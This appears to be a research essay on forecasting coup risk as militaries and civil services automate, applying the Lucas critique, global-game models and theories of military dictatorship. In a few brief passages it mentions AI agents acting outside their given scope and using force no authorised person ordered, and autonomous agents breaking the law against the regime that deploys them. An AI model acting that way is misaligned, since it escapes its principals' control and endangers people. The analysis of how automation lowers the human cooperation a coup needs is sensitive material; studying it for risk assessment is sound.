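Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, surveyed every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical support for the critique. Using tests of super exogeneity, they also rejected it for British money demand, and they pointed to numerous other studies with similar results. But Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, concluded from the survey that careful formal tests of the critique's practical importance were hard to find. If few people have tested for the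 effect properly, it could be larger than the published evidence suggests.

*Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch 2002) makes the most detailed case for a small effect. Several studies had found that the Federal Reserve changed how it set interest rates around 1980, yet simple equations for output and inflation often seemed to have stayed the same. To explain this, Rudebusch simulated economies in which the critique was true by construction, because households and firms looked ahead and knew the central bank's rule. Halfway through each simulated history, he changed the rule by about as much as researchers had estimated for the United States. He then fitted equations that predicted output and inflation only from past data, and ran a Chow test for a break at the date of the rule change.

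Rudebusch simulated 5,000 histories for every combination of economy and rule change, each with 120 quarters under each rule. The test for a change in the coefficients is designed to give a false positive about 5% of the time. The coefficients really had changed in these economies, but the test detected this in only 6% of histories in the median case and 15.8% in the best case. This was despite conditions that made detection easier, since the test used the correct date and people in the simulation recognised the new rule immediately. The coefficients differed little between rules, so the test was not missing large changes.

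One assumption made a big difference. When he roughly doubled the sensitivity of output to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45%. A coefficient can therefore seem stable either because policy has hardly changed or because the coefficient does not depend much on policy. In Lucas's notation, for a small change,

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\lambda}\,\Delta\lambda$$

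The same arithmetic applies to coups. In the earlier example with three commanders, the crisis coefficient on the log scale was 1.53, and it fell by 0.51 for each commander that a plot no longer needed. If automation has so far replaced the equivalent of a tenth of a commander, the coefficient has fallen to about 1.48. That change is too small to detect in coup data, and ignoring it would not make forecasts noticeably worse.

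Rudebusch qualified this reassurance by warning that a model that has coped with past policy changes may be unsuitable for changes outside historical experience. Replacing soldiers with machines is well outside that experience.

### Weak tests and thresholds

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, replied that researchers had failed to find the effect because they used the wrong tests. The standard Chow test assumes that the unexplained variation in an equation is the same size before and after a policy change. In their simulated economy, a change in monetary policy cut that variation by more than half for both output and inflation, which makes the test much less likely to detect that the coefficients have also changed.

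Lubik and Surico also simulated a different kind of policy change. If a central bank raises its interest rate by less than one point for each extra point of inflation, real borrowing costs fall as inflation rises, and in models of this type expectations no longer settle on a single path. They do when the response is more than one point. Estimates of the Federal Reserve's response before 1979 are often below one. Rudebusch had raised two such estimates, 0.81 and 0.86, to 1.1 because his method required a stable economy. Lubik and Surico raised the response from 0.4 to 1.5, which crosses the threshold, and in another version from 1.5 to 2.5, which stays above it.

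| Simulated change in the response to inflation | Equation | Detected by the standard test | Detected by a test that allows for unequal variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 1.5, crossing the threshold | Output | 3% | 17% |
| 0.4 to 1.5, crossing the threshold | Inflation | 9% | 45% |
| 1.5 to 2.5, staying above it | Output | 6% | 16% |
| 1.5 to 2.5, staying above it | Inflation | 10% | 23% |

When policy crossed the threshold, the standard test detected the change in the output equation less often than the 5% expected by chance. The corrected test did much better but still missed that change 83% of the time. Lubik and Surico applied both tests to American data from 1960 to 2005. The standard test found no break in the equations for output or inflation, while the corrected test found breaks in both, which they dated to the early 1980s.

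This is good evidence that earlier studies accepted stability too easily. It is weaker evidence that the Federal Reserve caused the breaks, because other things also changed in those years, and Lubik and Surico acknowledge that their results depend on their model. They also differ from Rudebusch in their simulation results, as well as on the statistics. In his simulations, the measure of how long inflation persists changed only modestly from one policy rule to another, while in theirs it fell by 58% when policy crossed the threshold. How much the critique matters in these models depends heavily on whether the policy change crosses that threshold.

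Automation could have little effect on a coup's chances until the plotter needs nobody else's help. Reducing the number of people a plot needs from thirty to twenty-nine would hardly affect its chances, and even a plot that needs only one other person can fail because that person refuses. Automating that last role would remove this risk. If gradual automation has had little visible effect on coups, that is therefore poor evidence about what automating the last role would do.

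### Structural models can also fail

Lucas's remedy was to build models from people's aims and expectations. Estrella and Fuhrer tested whether such models were more stable in practice, using American data from 1966 to 1997. They compared equations based only on past values with equations that included expectations of future output and inflation. They split the data in late 1979, when the Federal Reserve changed its operating procedures under its new chairman, Paul Volcker.

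The backward-looking equations passed, with a p-value of 0.35. The forward-looking equations failed, with a p-value below one in a trillion, and a version with more flexible errors also failed, with a p-value of 0.0015. Many economists would have predicted the opposite, since researchers had built the forward-looking models partly to keep working when policy changed.

The details make the contrast less stark. In the simplest forward-looking model, only the intercepts changed significantly. The slopes may have appeared stable because the model fitted so badly that almost any slope was compatible with the data. In the backward-looking equations, Estrella and Fuhrer found a break in 1983 (p = 0.019) when they searched for one at an unknown date. When they also allowed the Federal Reserve's rule to change at an unknown date, none of the models was stable.

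Replacing a coup regression with a theory of how officers behave is not enough to avoid the problem. If the theory misdescribes what officers want or how they form expectations, its parameters will change too.

### When a change is modest

Leeper and Zha (2002), in *Modest Policy Interventions*, offer a way to judge whether a change is large enough to matter before there is enough data to test for it. They call a policy action modest if it does not significantly shift people's beliefs about which policy regime they are in. When an action is modest, a forecaster can still rely on the old equation even though policy has changed somewhat.

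"Modest Policy Interventions" divides the effect of a policy action into two parts. The direct effect is what would happen if everyone continued to believe that the policy regime was unchanged. The expectations-formation effect is the further effect of any change in those beliefs, which is the subject of Lucas's argument. In practice, the paper counts an action as modest if its direct effect is less than two standard deviations from zero, based on the usual variation in such effects. A larger effect is a warning that people may start to wonder whether the old policy regime still holds.

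Their simulations show why persistence matters. The central bank follows a regime with money growth of either about 3% or about 13% a year. People see how fast money is growing and infer from that which regime is in force. When the bank expanded money slightly faster than normal every month for four years, people's confidence that they were in the low-growth regime fell from 98% to 4%. The resulting change in their behaviour cut output by nearly 4%, cancelling almost all of the direct gain. When the bank packed the same total stimulus into four months, people quickly concluded that the regime had changed, but reversed that view once money growth returned to normal. After four years, the effect of their shifting beliefs was very small.

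How long people expect a new regime to last also matters. When the high-growth regime typically lasted one year instead of ten, the same four years of faster growth reduced confidence in the low-growth regime only to 38%, and the expectations-formation effect was small. Leeper and Zha found in American data that many of the actions the Federal Reserve routinely considered were modest.

The two-standard-deviation rule can be wrong in both directions. When the regimes were more alike, with money growth of 6.4% and 9.4%, the rule gave a warning even though people's beliefs hardly moved. It can also give false reassurance if people already believe that the regime has changed, because a tiny action may then shift their beliefs a lot even though its direct effect looks harmless.

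### What a plotter must expect

For coups, an automation programme is modest if it does not significantly change what a plotter must expect of soldiers and officials. The following example applies Leeper and Zha's approach to a coup, with invented numbers. A capital has ten army units, and a coup succeeds only if none of them resists. Each unit has a 70% probability of not resisting, independently of the others, so the chance of success is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. In ordinary politics, that probability varies between 65% and 75% as governments become more or less popular, so the chance of success normally lies between 1.3% and 5.6%.

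Now suppose the defence ministry replaces some units with machines that only the plotter commands, so those units never resist.

| Units replaced | Chance that no unit resists | Compared with the ordinary range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | Inside |
| One | 4.0% | Inside |
| Two | 5.8% | Just outside |
| Three | 8.2% | Outside |
| Five | 16.8% | Far outside |
| Eight | 49% | Far outside |
| All ten | 100% | No human unit left |

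By this standard, replacing one unit is a modest change, but replacing three is not. The figures include only the direct effect, because they assume that the remaining human units behave as before. But if officers in the other seven units realise that a coup has become easier, they have more reason to stay out of its way. If the chance that each does so rises from 70% to 80%, the chance of success becomes 21% instead of 8.2%. Of the total rise of about 18 percentage points, 5 come from the machines and 13 from the officers' new expectations.

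The result depends just as much on who commands the machines. If a single automated unit always fought for the president and the plotter could not bypass it, the coup in this example would have no chance of success. The example also simplifies by assuming that units decide independently. In Singh's account, officers watch each other, so one visible defection or refusal could change the decisions of several units at once.

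Officers may also learn about automation gradually. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 2% chance that the palace guard can now act without its soldiers, then sees a series of drills, each twice as likely if the guard has this ability as if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the officer's estimate rises to 57% after six drills and 95% after ten. A single dramatic demonstration, fifty times as likely if the guard has the ability, would raise it to only about 50%, and six later drills, each twice as likely if the guard lacks the ability, would bring it back below 2%. A steady programme of small purchases and exercises may therefore change officers' behaviour more than one parade of armed robots.

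Announcing automation could change expectations before any machines arrive. Leeper and Zha left announcements out of their analysis, but Harrison (2014) applied their approach to announced paths for interest rates. He argued that estimates of an announcement's effects are reliable only if the announcement is unlikely to make people revise their beliefs about how policy works. A president who announces that machines will replace the palace guard next year intends to change beliefs, so a forecaster should not call the announcement modest just because the guard is still human.

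Forecasters can't calculate a standard deviation for automation as they can for monetary policy, because there is no long series of small automation programmes. The example uses a range from 65% to 75% instead. Forecasters have to choose such a range based on what they know about the country's army, and should check whether a slightly wider or narrower one would change the verdict.

### What to measure

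The measures below count the places where someone's refusal could still obstruct a coup. For judging whether a plotter needs fewer people, they are more useful than the number of drones a country owns, which is a poor guide.

| Measure | What to count | Change that would matter to a plotter |
|---|---|---|
| Force without human consent | Units near the capital that could use force even if every soldier and operator refused | Enough such units to take or hold the main government buildings |
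| Command | The fewest people who can order the machines to act, and the fewest who can stop them | One person or office can do either alone |
| Suppliers | Independent developers whose software runs the machines | One developer can update or disable most of them |
| Official functions | Steps in paying troops, issuing warrants, cutting communications or certifying election results that no employee could block | A new ruler could run the state for weeks without the cooperation of civil servants |

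Forecasters should count only the units that could reach the capital in time when they calculate what share can act without consent. A few dozen machines around the president's office could decide a coup that is over in a day, while a large automated force on a distant border may have no influence on it.

Rules on human control vary in how much control they require. One rule might require an operator to approve every shot. Another might let a commander choose the area and type of target in the morning and leave the machines to work until evening. Both involve human judgement, but under the second a soldier who objects at noon may be unable to stop anything. A forecaster also needs to find out whether the machines are built to require approval or whether only a regulation requires it, because a plotter who already intends to break the constitution is unlikely to obey a regulation.

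Even when a person must approve every use of force, the number of people giving approval can fall sharply. Suppose twenty soldiers each control one weapon, and each independently has a 70% chance of obeying an order to fire on a crowd. On average six refuse, and the chance that all twenty obey is less than 0.1%. If one operator with the same 70% chance of obeying approves every shot for twenty drones, the chance that the whole force obeys is 70%. The first measure would show no automation in either case, because a person approves every use of force in both. Forecasters should therefore also record how much force each person controls.

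To assess command, suppose five officials hold keys to the automated force. If any two can activate it, a plotter needs only two of them, and blocking an order takes four refusals. If activation takes any four, the plotter needs four, and two refusals are enough to block it. The second arrangement is much harder to misuse, even though the number of keyholders is the same. Revocation needs a separate check, because a general who can start the machines may not be the only person who can stop them.

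AI agents sometimes act outside the scope they were given, so a forecaster should not assume that the machines will always do what the authorised people on this list order. Unreliable machines could make a plot harder to plan, but they could also use force that no authorised person had ordered.

Disputes between governments and AI developers over military use can provide evidence about who commands the machines. If a company can withdraw its model in the middle of an operation, its executives can stop the machines, and a coup plotter must take those executives into account. If the armed forces run their own copy of the model on their own computers, the company may have lost that power when it handed over the software. A contract that prohibits certain uses gives weaker control than either the ability to withdraw the model or possession of a copy, because somebody still has to detect a breach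 and be able to act on it.

Counting suppliers by the name on the machine can be misleading too. A better measure is the effective number of suppliers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. If five manufacturers each supply 20% of the machines and develop their own software, the effective number is 5. If four of them buy their software from the same developer, the machines still carry five names, but that developer's share is 80% and the effective number is about 1.5.

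A new ruler also needs the civil service to pay the soldiers, move money, issue arrest warrants and instruct local governments. If officials refuse, the coup may fail within weeks even though it succeeded in the capital. To measure how much their ability to refuse protects against a coup, a forecaster can follow each function from order to result and mark every step at which an employee could stop it. Steps that the new ruler could easily bypass, or reassign to a loyal temporary worker, should not count.

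### Assistance and replacement

AI can do a lot of work for a state without replacing anyone who could refuse an order. A model that translates intercepted messages or drafts police reports may save thousands of hours, but officers still decide whether to make an arrest. Spending on AI, the number of staff who use it and the hours it saves are therefore poor measures of whose cooperation a plotter no longer needs. The useful test is whether an action would go ahead if the person refused to take part. If it would, AI has replaced that person for this purpose, even if they still have a job and a title. Otherwise, AI is assisting them.

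The hardest cases are those in which a person approves the machine's decisions without examining them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that states use, including automated licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in the United Kingdom and Lavender, which the Israeli military has reportedly used to identify suspected militants. The paper reports that human oversight can become ineffective because a system's users do not comply with it. In such a case, an organisation chart would show a human check even though the check has little effect.

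An agency could test whether staff approval is a real check on an automated system by planting errors among the system's recommendations and recording how many its staff catch. If they catch 2 out of 100, their approval adds almost nothing in ordinary work. They might still refuse an order to arrest members of parliament, because people often stop paying attention to routine decisions but still notice a shocking one. A low refusal rate in daily work is therefore a reason to doubt that staff would stop a coup, but it does not show what they would do in one.

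AI can also go from assisting staff to replacing them without any single decision to do so. An agency might first have staff check every recommendation, then only the doubtful ones, and later leave vacant posts unfilled because the work is getting done. The software might be the same throughout, so a forecaster needs staffing records and operating procedures, as well as announcements of new AI systems, to detect the change.

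### What the evidence from 2026 supports

Sania and colleagues found that the same features enable authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, although in different combinations. They had expected the features to differ greatly. The shared features included the use of administrative data for policing and political punishment, and incomplete regulation that failed to deter misuse. They also found that centralised systems under executive control often escaped formal oversight, especially in the security services and the military, while fragmented systems involved so many organisations that responsibility became unclear.

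For the command measure, a forecaster cannot assume that control over an old democracy's AI systems is divided just because the country has courts and an elected legislature. Country B, the rich old democracy in the earlier forecasts, might have strong constitutional limits on its president but weak limits on who can use a particular police database. A model based on its regime age and Polity score would not reflect that difference.

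The same evidence is much less informative about replacing soldiers. Sania and colleagues chose systems for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information. These systems help a state find or classify people, which may help a ruler catch plotters early, but they cannot take the place of soldiers who refuse orders. The sample is also small and includes only systems with enough public documentation in English, so we cannot infer from it how common these systems are, or what share of any country's armed force can operate without soldiers' consent.

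Their method could still help collect the missing measurements. They traced each system's history from the original idea to its current use, drawing on sources such as procurement notices, technical audits, investigative reporting and official statements. They also recorded how it connected to other government systems, who supervised it and whether anyone had overridden its safeguards. A forecaster could ask the same questions about a presidential guard or a payments office. The most sensitive answers will often be secret, so the result should be a range. Treating missing information as proof that nothing has changed would bias the forecast toward the old coefficients.

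Forecasters in late 2026 can reasonably treat automation as modest in most countries when predicting coup attempts over the next year, because armies and civil services still consist mainly of people who can refuse orders. This judgement is less secure for the coefficients that depend most on officers' expectations, such as the one on regime age.

Automation is likely to matter first in small forces close to a ruler. A president protected by 300 guards could replace most of them with automated systems under a single contract, and national figures on military personnel would barely change. A forecaster who learned of such a contract should stop relying on the old coefficients for that country, even if automation remained negligible everywhere else.

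Forecasters should always compare current conditions with those of the period that produced the coefficients. In the ten-unit example, replacing one unit a year raises the chance of success from 2.8% to 4.0%, then to 5.8% and then to 8.2%. A forecaster who compared each year only with the one before would see three increases of about the same proportion and might call each one modest, even though the chance has nearly tripled from its level under the original human garrison.

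## Modelling the plotters' choices directly

Lucas's remedy was to model people's choices, so that a forecaster can change the circumstances in the model and work out what people would then do. Baker and colleagues built such a model of coups in July 2026. It includes the equation behind the forecasts for Country A and Country B. The rest of the model describes how people decide whether to join a coup when each has to guess what the others will do.

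### How the game works

Each country-year is a separate two-stage game. In the first stage, everyone learns $b$, the average benefit that a participant would get from a successful coup. If $b$ is positive, there is a coup attempt, and many people decide at the same time whether to join. Otherwise there is no attempt. Baker and colleagues call these people citizens but note that they could equally be officers or politicians.

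Let $A$ be the share who join, from 0 to 1, and let $\theta$ be the strength of the regime. The coup succeeds if $A \ge \theta$, so a regime with a strength of 0.3 falls if at least 30% join. A regime with a strength of zero or less falls even if nobody joins, and one with a strength above 1 survives even if everybody does. People who stay out get nothing. Those who join get

$$b \;\text{ if } A \ge \theta, \qquad -k \;\text{ if } A < \theta$$

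where $k$ is the cost of having taken part in a failed coup.

When strength is between 0 and 1, joining pays only if enough others join. If everyone knew the exact strength, two outcomes would be stable, one in which all join and one in which nobody does, and the model could not say which to expect. Economists get around this with a "global game", in which each person has a slightly different private impression of the regime's strength:

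$$x_i = \theta + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

An impression of weakness encourages a person to join, both because the regime is probably weak and because other people have probably noticed the same thing. In equilibrium, everyone joins whose impression falls below a common cutoff. A person exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, so the chance of success as that person sees it, $P^*$, must satisfy

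$$P^* b - (1 - P^*)k = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P^* = \frac{k}{b + k}$$

With a benefit of 0.45 and a cost of 1, the person at the cutoff needs to believe the coup has a 69% chance of succeeding.

The result becomes very simple as the noise shrinks towards zero. The person at the cutoff then knows the regime's strength almost exactly but has no idea whether other people's impressions are higher or lower. As far as this person can tell, the share who will join is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so the chance that it reaches $\theta$ is $1 - \theta$. Setting that equal to $P^*$, with $k = 1$, gives the strength below which a regime falls:

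$$\theta^* = \frac{b}{1 + b}$$

For a benefit of 0.45, the threshold is 0.31, so a regime with a strength of 0.5 survives. If half the people joined, the regime would fall and everyone who joined would gain, but they stay out because each expects too many others to stay out. Singh similarly describes officers who back whichever side they expect the rest to back.

### Estimates and counterfactuals

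To fit the game to data, Baker and colleagues let the benefit and the regime's strength depend on a country's features:

$$b = X\beta + \varepsilon, \qquad \theta = z + u, \qquad z = X\zeta$$

Here $z$ is the mean strength of regimes with those features, and $\varepsilon$ and $u$ are random terms with a standard deviation of 1. An attempt happens whenever $b$ is positive, which produces the probit used earlier. Given an attempt, the coup succeeds with probability $\Phi(\theta^* - z)$, averaged over the possible values of $b$.

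Of the 839 country-years with coup attempts, 376 had a successful one. A version of the model with no predictors estimates the average benefit at −1.419 and mean strength at 0.40. The paper's text gives the implied attempt rate as 0.068, which must be a slip, because $\Phi(-1.419)$ and the actual share (839 out of 10,764) are both 0.078.

This simple version sets the noise to zero, while a fuller version estimates it from the size of each attempt. Baker and colleagues treat the 198 coup-years labelled conspiratorial in the data as weak attacks, which drew under 10% of potential participants, and the 82 labelled popular as strong attacks, which drew over 90%. None of the weak attacks succeeded and 71 of the strong ones did. The lack of successful weak attacks may be true by definition, since the Cline Center's conspiracies are foiled plots. If so, a small conspiracy that worked would appear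 under another label. An AI-enabled coup would be this missing case, a success with hardly any participants.

Using the fuller version and only the country-years with complete data, they asked how the past would have differed if one feature had been one standard deviation higher in every country.

| Change in every country | Coups | Failed | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the actual record) | 398 | 225 | 173 |
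| More democracy | 370 | 207 | 163 |
| More coup-proofing | 398 | 198 | 200 |
| More reliable information | 398 | 225 | 173 |

In the model, a one-standard-deviation rise in democracy reduces coups by about 7%, because plotters gain less from a coup in a democracy, not because democracies are harder to overthrow. The 7% figure is hard to reproduce. A one-standard-deviation rise is 7 points on the Polity scale, which lowers the benefit index by 0.074, and the published estimates imply that this would reduce coups by about 11%. If the simulation capped scores at 10, that would explain part of the gap.

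Better information changes neither the number of coups nor their overall success. It reduces the number of strong attacks that fail from 3 to about 1, but three events are too few to support much of a conclusion.

The coup-proofing result, 15.5% more successful coups, has the unexpected sign discussed earlier. If a forecaster represented an automated palace guard by raising the country's coup-proofing score, the model would therefore predict that the guard helps plotters, whoever commands it.

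Baker and colleagues call these simulations thought experiments. Each changes one factor and holds the rest fixed, but in practice a change in democracy, for example, may also affect growth or the age of regimes.

### Adding an automated force

The game can include machines directly. Some argue that machines would raise the risk of a coup, and others that they would lower it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated militaries could make coups more likely, but could also let a leader rule with far fewer supporters. The illustrative calculations below extend the simple version of the game and are not from Baker and colleagues.

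Suppose an automated force is worth $m$ participants, on the scale where 1 means everybody. If the plotters command it, the coup succeeds when $A + m \ge \theta$. People then play the same game as before against a regime that is weaker by $m$, so the threshold rises to

$$\theta^* = \frac{b}{1+b} + m$$

If the incumbent commands the force, the threshold becomes $b/(1+b) - m$. The table uses $m = 0.5$, a mean strength of 0.40 and a benefit of 0.45. The benefit figure is the average among country-years with a coup attempt in the version without predictors.

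| | No automated force | Plotters command it | Incumbent commands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for regime strength | 0.31 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 46% | 66% | 28% |
| Chance that the regime falls even if nobody joins | 34% | 54% | 18% |
| Chance that it survives even if everybody joins | 27% | 14% | 46% |

The same machines raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points or lower it by nearly as much, depending on who commands them. A much smaller force, equivalent to a tenth of all participants, would raise it only to 50% or lower it only to 42%.

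In the first column, a third of regimes facing an attempt would fall even if nobody joined it, and more than a quarter would survive even if everybody did, so human participation decides the outcome in only 38% of cases. This follows from the assumption that regime strength has a standard deviation of 1. Baker and colleagues treat that as a choice of scale, as it would be in an ordinary probit. But participation runs from 0 to 1, which already fixes the scale, so the assumption implies that regime strength varies a lot relative to the effect of people joining. If the standard deviation were 0.5 and the success rate without machines were still 46%, the same automated force would move it to 82% or 14%. The figures of 66% and 28% therefore reliably show the direction of the effect but not its size.

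In the simple version, the machines don't change how strong a regime (net of the machines) people are willing to take on. With noisy impressions, though, people rely partly on what is publicly known about the regime, so a force that everybody knows about changes their willingness to join. If the benefit and mean strength stay the same but $\sigma$ is 1, close to the 1.02 that Baker and colleagues estimate in the fuller version without predictors, the chance of success starts at 41%. The plotters' machines would raise it to 61% if people were no more willing to join than before. Once people respond, it reaches 70%, and the extra nine points come entirely from people expecting each other to be bolder.

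In their preferred estimates, the noise also grows over time. If $\sigma$ rose above about 2.5, the game could again have more than one equilibrium and so no longer give a single forecast. Convincing fakes might raise $\sigma$, while better surveillance of the regime by its own officers might lower it.

All this assumes that the machines stay on their owner's side. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes this for authoritarian states, arguing that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense and that autonomous AI agents could break the law and undermine the regime that uses them. The table allows a rough estimate of how much unreliability an incumbent could tolerate. If the incumbent's machine force goes over to the plotters with probability $r$, the chance of a successful coup is $28\% \times (1-r) + 66\% \times r$. This stays below the original 46% as long as $r$ is under about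 47%. So even a fairly unreliable machine guard would leave the incumbent better off if it supplements the human guard. If it replaces the human guard, the regime's own strength falls as well, and the tolerable risk is smaller.

### Attempts that ignore the odds

Every history in the coup-proofing simulation has 398 coup attempts, both before and after the force is automated. This is because the model assumes that an attempt depends only on whether $b$ is positive, not on regime strength. In the model, plotters facing a president with a loyal automated guard would therefore attempt coups as often as before but fail more often.

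Baker and colleagues need some assumption of this kind to separate the benefit of a coup from its feasibility using only the records of attempts and outcomes. But the assumption is hard to believe, because it implies that whoever sets the coup in motion in the first stage of the game doesn't consider whether it will succeed, while the people in the second stage consider this carefully.

Suppose instead that the instigators weigh the odds before they act. A coup with a chance of success $P$ is worth attempting if

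$$P\,b > (1 - P)\,k \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad \frac{b}{k} > \frac{1 - P}{P}$$

At a 46% chance of success, the benefit must be at least 1.15 times the cost. The required ratio drops to 0.52 if the plotters command the automated force and rises to 2.60 if the incumbent does. These figures treat the odds as fixed, but more people join when the prize is bigger, which improves the odds. Solving for both at once lowers the required ratio to 0.89 in the first case, 0.50 if the plotters command the force, and 1.58 if the incumbent does.

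The benefit index has a standard deviation of 1, and 7.8% of country-years now have an attempt. If a change in the required ratio moves the threshold on that index by the same amount, lowering the ratio from 0.89 to 0.50 raises the share of country-years with an attempt to about 15%, and raising it to 1.58 reduces the share to about 1.7%. A serious forecast would have to re-estimate the whole model with the new rule, but a forecast that assumes attempts don't depend on the odds could clearly miss most of automation's effect.

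The critique returns at this point, because if plotters do weigh the odds, the coefficients labelled "benefit" contain more than benefits. Under the new rule, with $k = 1$, the index that determines attempts is

$$I = X\beta - \frac{1 - P}{P}$$

A predictor that affects only the benefit keeps its coefficient when $P$ changes, and automation shifts just the constant. This is the kind of error that economic forecasters corrected by adjusting the intercept. But a predictor that also affects the regime's strength changes $P$, and its coefficient has an extra part,

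$$-\,\zeta\,\frac{\phi(\theta^* - z)}{P^2}$$

where $\zeta$ is its effect on strength and $\phi$ is the height of the normal curve. With the numbers above, and ignoring the effect of $b$ on the odds, this part shrinks by 54% if the plotters command the machines. If the incumbent does, it grows to 2.4 times its former size, because when the odds are already poor, any further drop sharply raises the prize that plotters require.

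Regime age is the obvious candidate for such a predictor. If old regimes have few coups because plotters expect soldiers to resist, age works through feasibility, and the published model includes it under benefits only because it has no other term for factors that deter attempts. The same is true of democracy if Forethought is right about why soldiers in democracies refuse. The calculation also complicates the earlier conclusion that the regime-age coefficient would weaken no matter who controls the machines. That conclusion relied on young regimes gaining the most from a loyal automated guard. If every incumbent gets the same guard, the effect of age on attempts could become stronger.

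Costs have a similar problem. Baker and colleagues set the cost, $k$, to 1 in every country and year, so their model can represent a harsher punishment for failure only as a smaller benefit. If AI surveillance doubled the expected cost to participants and the benefit stayed at 0.45, the threshold would fall from 0.31 to 0.18 and the chance of success from 46% to 41%. The number of attempts would not change, although the punishment is presumably meant to deter them.

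### Why the benefit of a coup is not fixed either

Even without these problems, the links between a country's features and $b$ would remain reduced-form. The game derives the decision to join from people's aims, but it doesn't explain why a richer country should offer a smaller prize. The coefficient on income reflects only the fact that richer countries had fewer coups. The Lucas critique therefore still applies to the structural model, but to these links instead of the decision to join.

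Zeilberger's *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) gives a reason to expect the link to change. What members of a ruler's inner circle would gain from a coup depends on what they already receive, which the ruler chooses. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the inner circle has 300 members in a population of 10,000. If they are sure of keeping their places under the present ruler but not under a challenger, the ruler can survive by giving each of them 43 units of private goods and has about 20,800 units left to spend at will. If they are as unsure of their places under the present ruler as under a challenger, they get 52 units each and the ruler has nothing left over. Spending on public goods, which the paper uses as a rough proxy for democratisation, also rises, from 352 to 602. If automation made a ruler's supporters feel more replaceable, the benefit of a coup would change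 even if the country's income did not, and its level of democracy might change too.

### Soldiers who weigh the odds

In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010) make the odds of success central to the decision to attempt a coup. A rich elite may build an army to prevent democracy, but the army can then seize power for itself. If repression fails and democracy comes, the new government inherits soldiers it doesn't need. The soldiers know that it will disband them as soon as it can, leaving them as ordinary workers.

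If they stage a coup, it succeeds with probability $\gamma$. A military government then taxes as heavily as it usefully can and shares the revenue among the soldiers, each of whom receives

$$w^M = \frac{\text{maximum tax revenue}}{\text{number of soldiers}}$$

in every later period. A worker in a democracy gets $a^L$ per period, counting public services. To prevent a coup, the democratic government has to pay soldiers at least

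$$w = \frac{\delta}{1 - \delta}\,\gamma\,(w^M - a^L)$$

during the transition, where $\delta$ is a discount factor, the value today of one unit received next period. Better odds raise the price of loyalty. But the government can't pay more than $w^M$ either, because that would already use up all the revenue it can raise. It can therefore buy off the army only if

$$\gamma \le \frac{1 - \delta}{\delta} \cdot \frac{w^M}{w^M - a^L}$$

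Above that limit, the soldiers attempt a coup. Everyone could be better off if the government promised the soldiers good pay for years, but the soldiers wouldn't believe the promise.

The odds from the automated-force example show how this differs from the model of Baker and colleagues. If $\delta = 0.7$ (equivalent to a discount rate of 5% a year over about seven years) and soldiers under a military government would earn three times what a worker gets in a democracy, the limit is 64%. Both numbers are invented. At odds of 46%, the government has to pay soldiers 2.2 times a worker's income, which it can afford. If the plotters gain an automated force and the odds rise to 66%, the government would have to pay 3.1 times a worker's income. It doesn't have that much, so a coup attempt follows. If the incumbent government has the force instead and the odds fall to 28%, it needs to pay only 1.3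 times.

Automation would also change other terms in these formulas. If machines replace half the soldiers, half as many people share the spoils of a coup, so $w^M$ roughly doubles and the limit in the example falls from 64% to 51%. A smaller rise in the odds would then reach the limit, even though the government has fewer soldiers to pay.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that democracy is easier to consolidate when the country needs its army for defence, because soldiers can then believe that the government will keep them. If machines took over national defence, officers in a new democracy would have good reason to expect dismissal and might attempt a coup while they still could.

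When Acemoglu and colleagues add natural resource revenue to their model, a successful military government takes all of it, which makes democracies more likely to fall to coups. Income from a few highly automated industries might be just as easy to seize. If so, coup risk could rise as a country becomes much richer, the opposite of what the published coefficient on income would predict. This extends Kulveit and colleagues' comparison of an economy run by AI to an oil state.

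A machine army would also change the elite's original choice. In the model, the elite use repression only if paying the soldiers costs them less than the taxes they expect under democracy. Machines that needed no pay and could not stage a coup would remove most of that cost. Such a country would have fewer coups and less chance of democracy.

This theory has gaps where the other model is strongest. It treats the army as a single actor, so it doesn't explain why some officers join a coup and others don't. Acemoglu and colleagues also take $\gamma$ and the size of the army needed for repression as given, and estimate nothing from data. A forecaster could combine their rule for when the army attempts a coup with the odds from the participation game, but nobody seems to have estimated the combination.

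Other theories describe the soldiers' choice differently. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, point out that disloyal soldiers have to overthrow the government and then defeat whatever enemy it was facing, so a stronger enemy can make them more loyal. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that an army can also betray a dictator by standing aside during a popular uprising. The participation game leaves out both considerations, since people who stay out get zero and the regime's strength is drawn at random. But much of that strength consists of other people's decisions to defend the ruler, which automation would also affect.

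### What could stay the same

The most durable assumption in these models is probably the simplest one, that people want to be on the winning side and fear the punishment for failure. Automated weapons don't change that for the people who still have a choice. A publicly known force on the plotters' side should therefore make others more willing to join, and a force on the incumbent's side should make them less willing. The exact threshold of $b/(1+b)$ is less certain, because it assumes people reason about each other's reasoning without limit. Baker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that laboratory evidence for this is weak. Heinemann (2024) found only limited support for the predictions of global games, and Helland and others (2021) found that models of people who think just a few steps ahead often explained behaviour better.

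A forecaster may not need the exact threshold. In the simple version of the game, if $b$ and $z$ stay the same, an automated force changes the chance of success from $P$ to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(P) \pm \frac{m}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of regime strength. The sign is plus if the plotters command the force and minus if the incumbent does. The current success rate already contains everything the forecaster needs to know about the average benefit and mean strength, so errors in estimating those separately do no harm. This is Marschak's Maxim again. The difficulty lies in $m/\tau$, since no coup in the data had an automated force from which to estimate it.

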